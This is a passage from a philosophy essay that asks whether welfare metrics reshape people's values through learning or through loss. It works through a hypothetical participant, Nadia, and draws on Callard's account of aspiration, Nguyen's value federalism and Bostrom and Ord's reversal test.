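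Nussbaum's list also includes practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and plan for it. A programme that changed Nadia's aims without her noticing could damage this ability even if it brought her more money and more friends. To tell whether it had, we would have to look at how her aims changed.

### How the change happened

One proposal is that a person's values are her own if she endorses them after reflecting on how she came to have them. Pettigrew points out that this test is too easy to pass. Someone the government nudged into parenthood would probably be thankful for the nudge when she reflected on it. Her endorsement would be circular in the same way as Nadia's approval of her salary.

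Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with preferences that come from learning. An adaptive preference depends on what is available, so it tends to disappear when the options change, while a preference based on experience doesn't reverse merely because another option has opened up. If Nadia went back to wanting friends nearby as soon as she found a well-paid job at home, we could suspect that she had played down friendship to make her situation bearable. But a preference may also last through habit. The parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fines ended, which seems more like habit than learning.

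In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) gives a fuller account of how someone can come to value something new through her own efforts. She starts from a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If my new value follows from values I already have, I am only working out the consequences of who I already was. If it doesn't, gaining it seems to be something that happened to me rather than something I did.

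Callard answers that people can work towards a value they don't yet fully understand, which she calls aspiration. A woman might join a choir partly for the company, but also because she suspects there is something in Bach that she can't hear yet. Callard would call her reason "proleptic", because she understands part of it now and will understand the rest only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. She has to keep up her interest when rehearsals bore her, and try to get the music right without knowing exactly what that involves. Her teacher can help but can't do this work for her.

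According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption that such changes start with a simple decision to be changed and then happen by themselves. Aspiration therefore differs greatly from Nadia's case. Nadia wasn't trying to value income more. She understood the earnings chart the first time she saw it, and it gave her nothing more to discover about why income was worth having.

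For Callard, the aspirant's future self has authority over her present one, so we judge her efforts by the standards of someone who doesn't exist yet. This explains how a learner can be wrong about what she is learning, but it brings back the danger of circularity. A young manager might admire the ruthless person he hopes to be, work hard to become him, and succeed. He has changed, but we would hesitate to say he has learned something, because we doubt that ruthlessness is worth having. Similarly, when we say the woman in the choir has learned something, we are assuming that Bach is worth hearing.

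### Values made for an institution

Nguyen looks for harm by asking how well a value fits the person who holds it. When he took up rock climbing, he first adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale. Other climbers do well with that aim, but he was miserable, felt inadequate and dreaded his climbing days. He then began to look for elegant climbs and tried to do them with delicacy and control, and he came home happy and rested.

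Nguyen takes the general idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks we find out which aims suit us by living with them. Interest and enjoyment count in an aim's favour, while boredom and listlessness count against it. If we adopt a metric exactly as we find it, we give up the chance to adjust it in response to these reactions.

His theory partly avoids the circle. Nguyen was miserable while he still cared about the difficulty scale, so he didn't need to adopt another aim to have evidence against this one. Nadia might likewise feel lonely on Sundays even though she now gives friendship a weight of only 0.2. An evaluator who asked about loneliness or boredom, as well as overall satisfaction, could notice that something was wrong.

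But feelings can adapt too, as Sen's widows suggest. Nguyen accepts that a person who cares only about money may be wholehearted and full of energy. A worthwhile aim can also be tiring. Someone who spends years campaigning against an unjust law may often be bored and discouraged, but that doesn't show she should care less about justice.

Nguyen thinks the aims institutions need are a bad fit for people. His example, borrowed from the historian Theodore Porter, is the hide, an old English measure of land equal to however much would support an average family. A hide was smaller where the soil was good, so only someone who knew the area could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so an official who has never seen the land can record acres and add them up. A ruler who gave each of his soldiers ten acres would treat them equally on paper, but only some of them could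 feed a family.

A measure of welfare that works across a whole country has to be more uniform, like an acre. Asking people to help design it, as Alexandrova recommends, would not fully solve the problem. Nguyen once set shared goals with colleagues from across his university's humanities departments. They chose 5% more academic posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to push for creative work, but they had no way to track creativity over the years as one group of representatives replaced another. Although they chose the goals themselves, the need for something countable still shaped the result.

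In return, people who share a metric can explain themselves easily, see whether they are making progress and work together with strangers. Nguyen thinks these benefits outweigh the losses for problems such as climate change and vaccination, but he finds it much harder to see what we would gain if everyone had the same specific aims in fitness, music or family life. He recommends "value federalism", in which we hold some values in common on a large scale and leave others to communities or individuals, much as some laws are national and others local. A health ministry could then set a target vaccination rate without anyone judging a friendship by its contribution to national well-being.

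### Don't families and schools do the same?

A defender of metrics can reply that families, schools and laws also form people's values, and that nobody chooses all of their values. Pettigrew agrees that the ends we choose must ultimately depend on ends that came from outside us.

Nguyen agrees too, and says the problem is being unable to adapt what we receive. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had valued exactly what she did in it. He thinks values from parents or a culture can be a starting point in the same way.

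This is a good answer, but it doesn't always favour families over metrics. A father who allows no questions about his religion leaves his children less room to adapt than a village that draws up its own measure of well-being and revises it every year. School grades are also standardised. Nguyen cites the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who argue that grades took their modern form mainly because it suited administrators and employers. His criticism therefore applies to some schools as much as to metrics, though metrics can still do harm.

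Pettigrew has a separate objection to governments shaping people's ends. Suppose a person hasn't decided how much weight to give his future self, and would decide against parenthood if he thought about it. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the government to nudge him towards parenthood, because this would give power over his ends to a body that already has so much power over his life. Pettigrew doesn't object to other people's influence in itself, since other people always shape our ends. He compares the nudge to making schools teach a political party's propaganda.

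Yet governments run schools partly to change what children care about. The comparison with propaganda suggests that this is acceptable when children also encounter competing views. Children at a decent school meet teachers who disagree with one another, read books that contradict what those teachers say, and go home to parents who may disagree with both. Nadia's chart has only one line, and if her employer, her bank and her government all judged her by it, she would have few places to hear another opinion.

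### Would a change in the other direction be better?

People who object to changes in values may just be attached to the ones they have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with the more reliable supply chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

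Nadia resembles both groups of customers, since she prefers her old life before the programme and her new life after it. She may prefer each partly because it is the one she has at the time. This is a further reason not to rely entirely on either set of values.

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for the debate about raising human intelligence. They ask people who think an increase would be bad whether a decrease would be good. Anyone who thinks both would be bad has to explain why the present level should be the best. Their rationale, quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, is that very few of the levels a quantity could take are likely to be even locally the best. They also accept that people who prefer the status quo can often meet this challenge.

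If a critic says it would be bad for a measure of welfare to make people give less weight to friendship, we can ask whether it would be good for them to give it more. If he says yes, he shows no sign of bias. If he says that any change would be bad, he may be able to defend this with Nguyen's theory. People who have adjusted their aims to their own lives may have reached weights that suit them, and pushing everyone in the same direction would make the fit worse for many of them. But this defence covers only people who have had the chance to adjust their aims. It wouldn't cover the widows, or someone who took her weights from an earlier metric without thinking.

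The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down, so it works for the weight on friendship but less well for Nussbaum's fear that people would stop regarding those they love as irreplaceable. She can say that this would change what love is, and that the change has no opposite for us to consider. We could still ask her whether people now grieve too much or too little, which is a fair question for anyone who thinks less grief would be a loss.

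### Learning or loss

These standards can all fail, but not all in the same cases, so we can use them to check one another. A change in values counts as learning if the person has come to see something that was worth caring about all along. The best evidence is that she can explain this without relying on the new standard, that she still sees what was good about what she gave up, and that she keeps her view after the pressure to hold it ends. The change counts as loss if she has stopped caring about something that is still good, and the only reason to favor the change is that she now approves of it.

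Imagine Nadia has moved and now gives friendship a weight of 0.2. In one version, she says that her salary pays for her mother's care, that she used to look down on money because she had never had any, and that she misses her friends. She would keep her job even if the charts stopped. In another version, she says her old friends held her back. When we ask what they held her back from, she mentions her earnings, and when we ask what the earnings are for, she shows us the chart. The scores in the table would be the same in both versions, even though Nadia seems to have learned something in the first and lost something in the second.

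An evaluator can't interview everyone at this length, but she can publish both rows of the table instead of comparing 6.8 with 7.2. If a programme raised Nadia's income score by 4 and lowered her friendship score by less than about 1.7, it would be an improvement by both her old weights and her new ones. The evaluator could then report a gain without deciding which weights were right. She should still check that the programme hadn't left Nadia valuing her whole life less, like the unhappy parent. If a programme is an improvement only by the new weights, its supporters need evidence besides the participants' later approval. They might show that participants had been wrong about what the new life would be like, or that poverty had limited what participants dared to want.

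Some cases will remain unclear. Nadia might say that her old friends were mostly people she happened to sit next to at school, and that she no longer sees why this should decide where she lives. She may have learned something true about those friendships, or a few years away may have made her forget what they were like.
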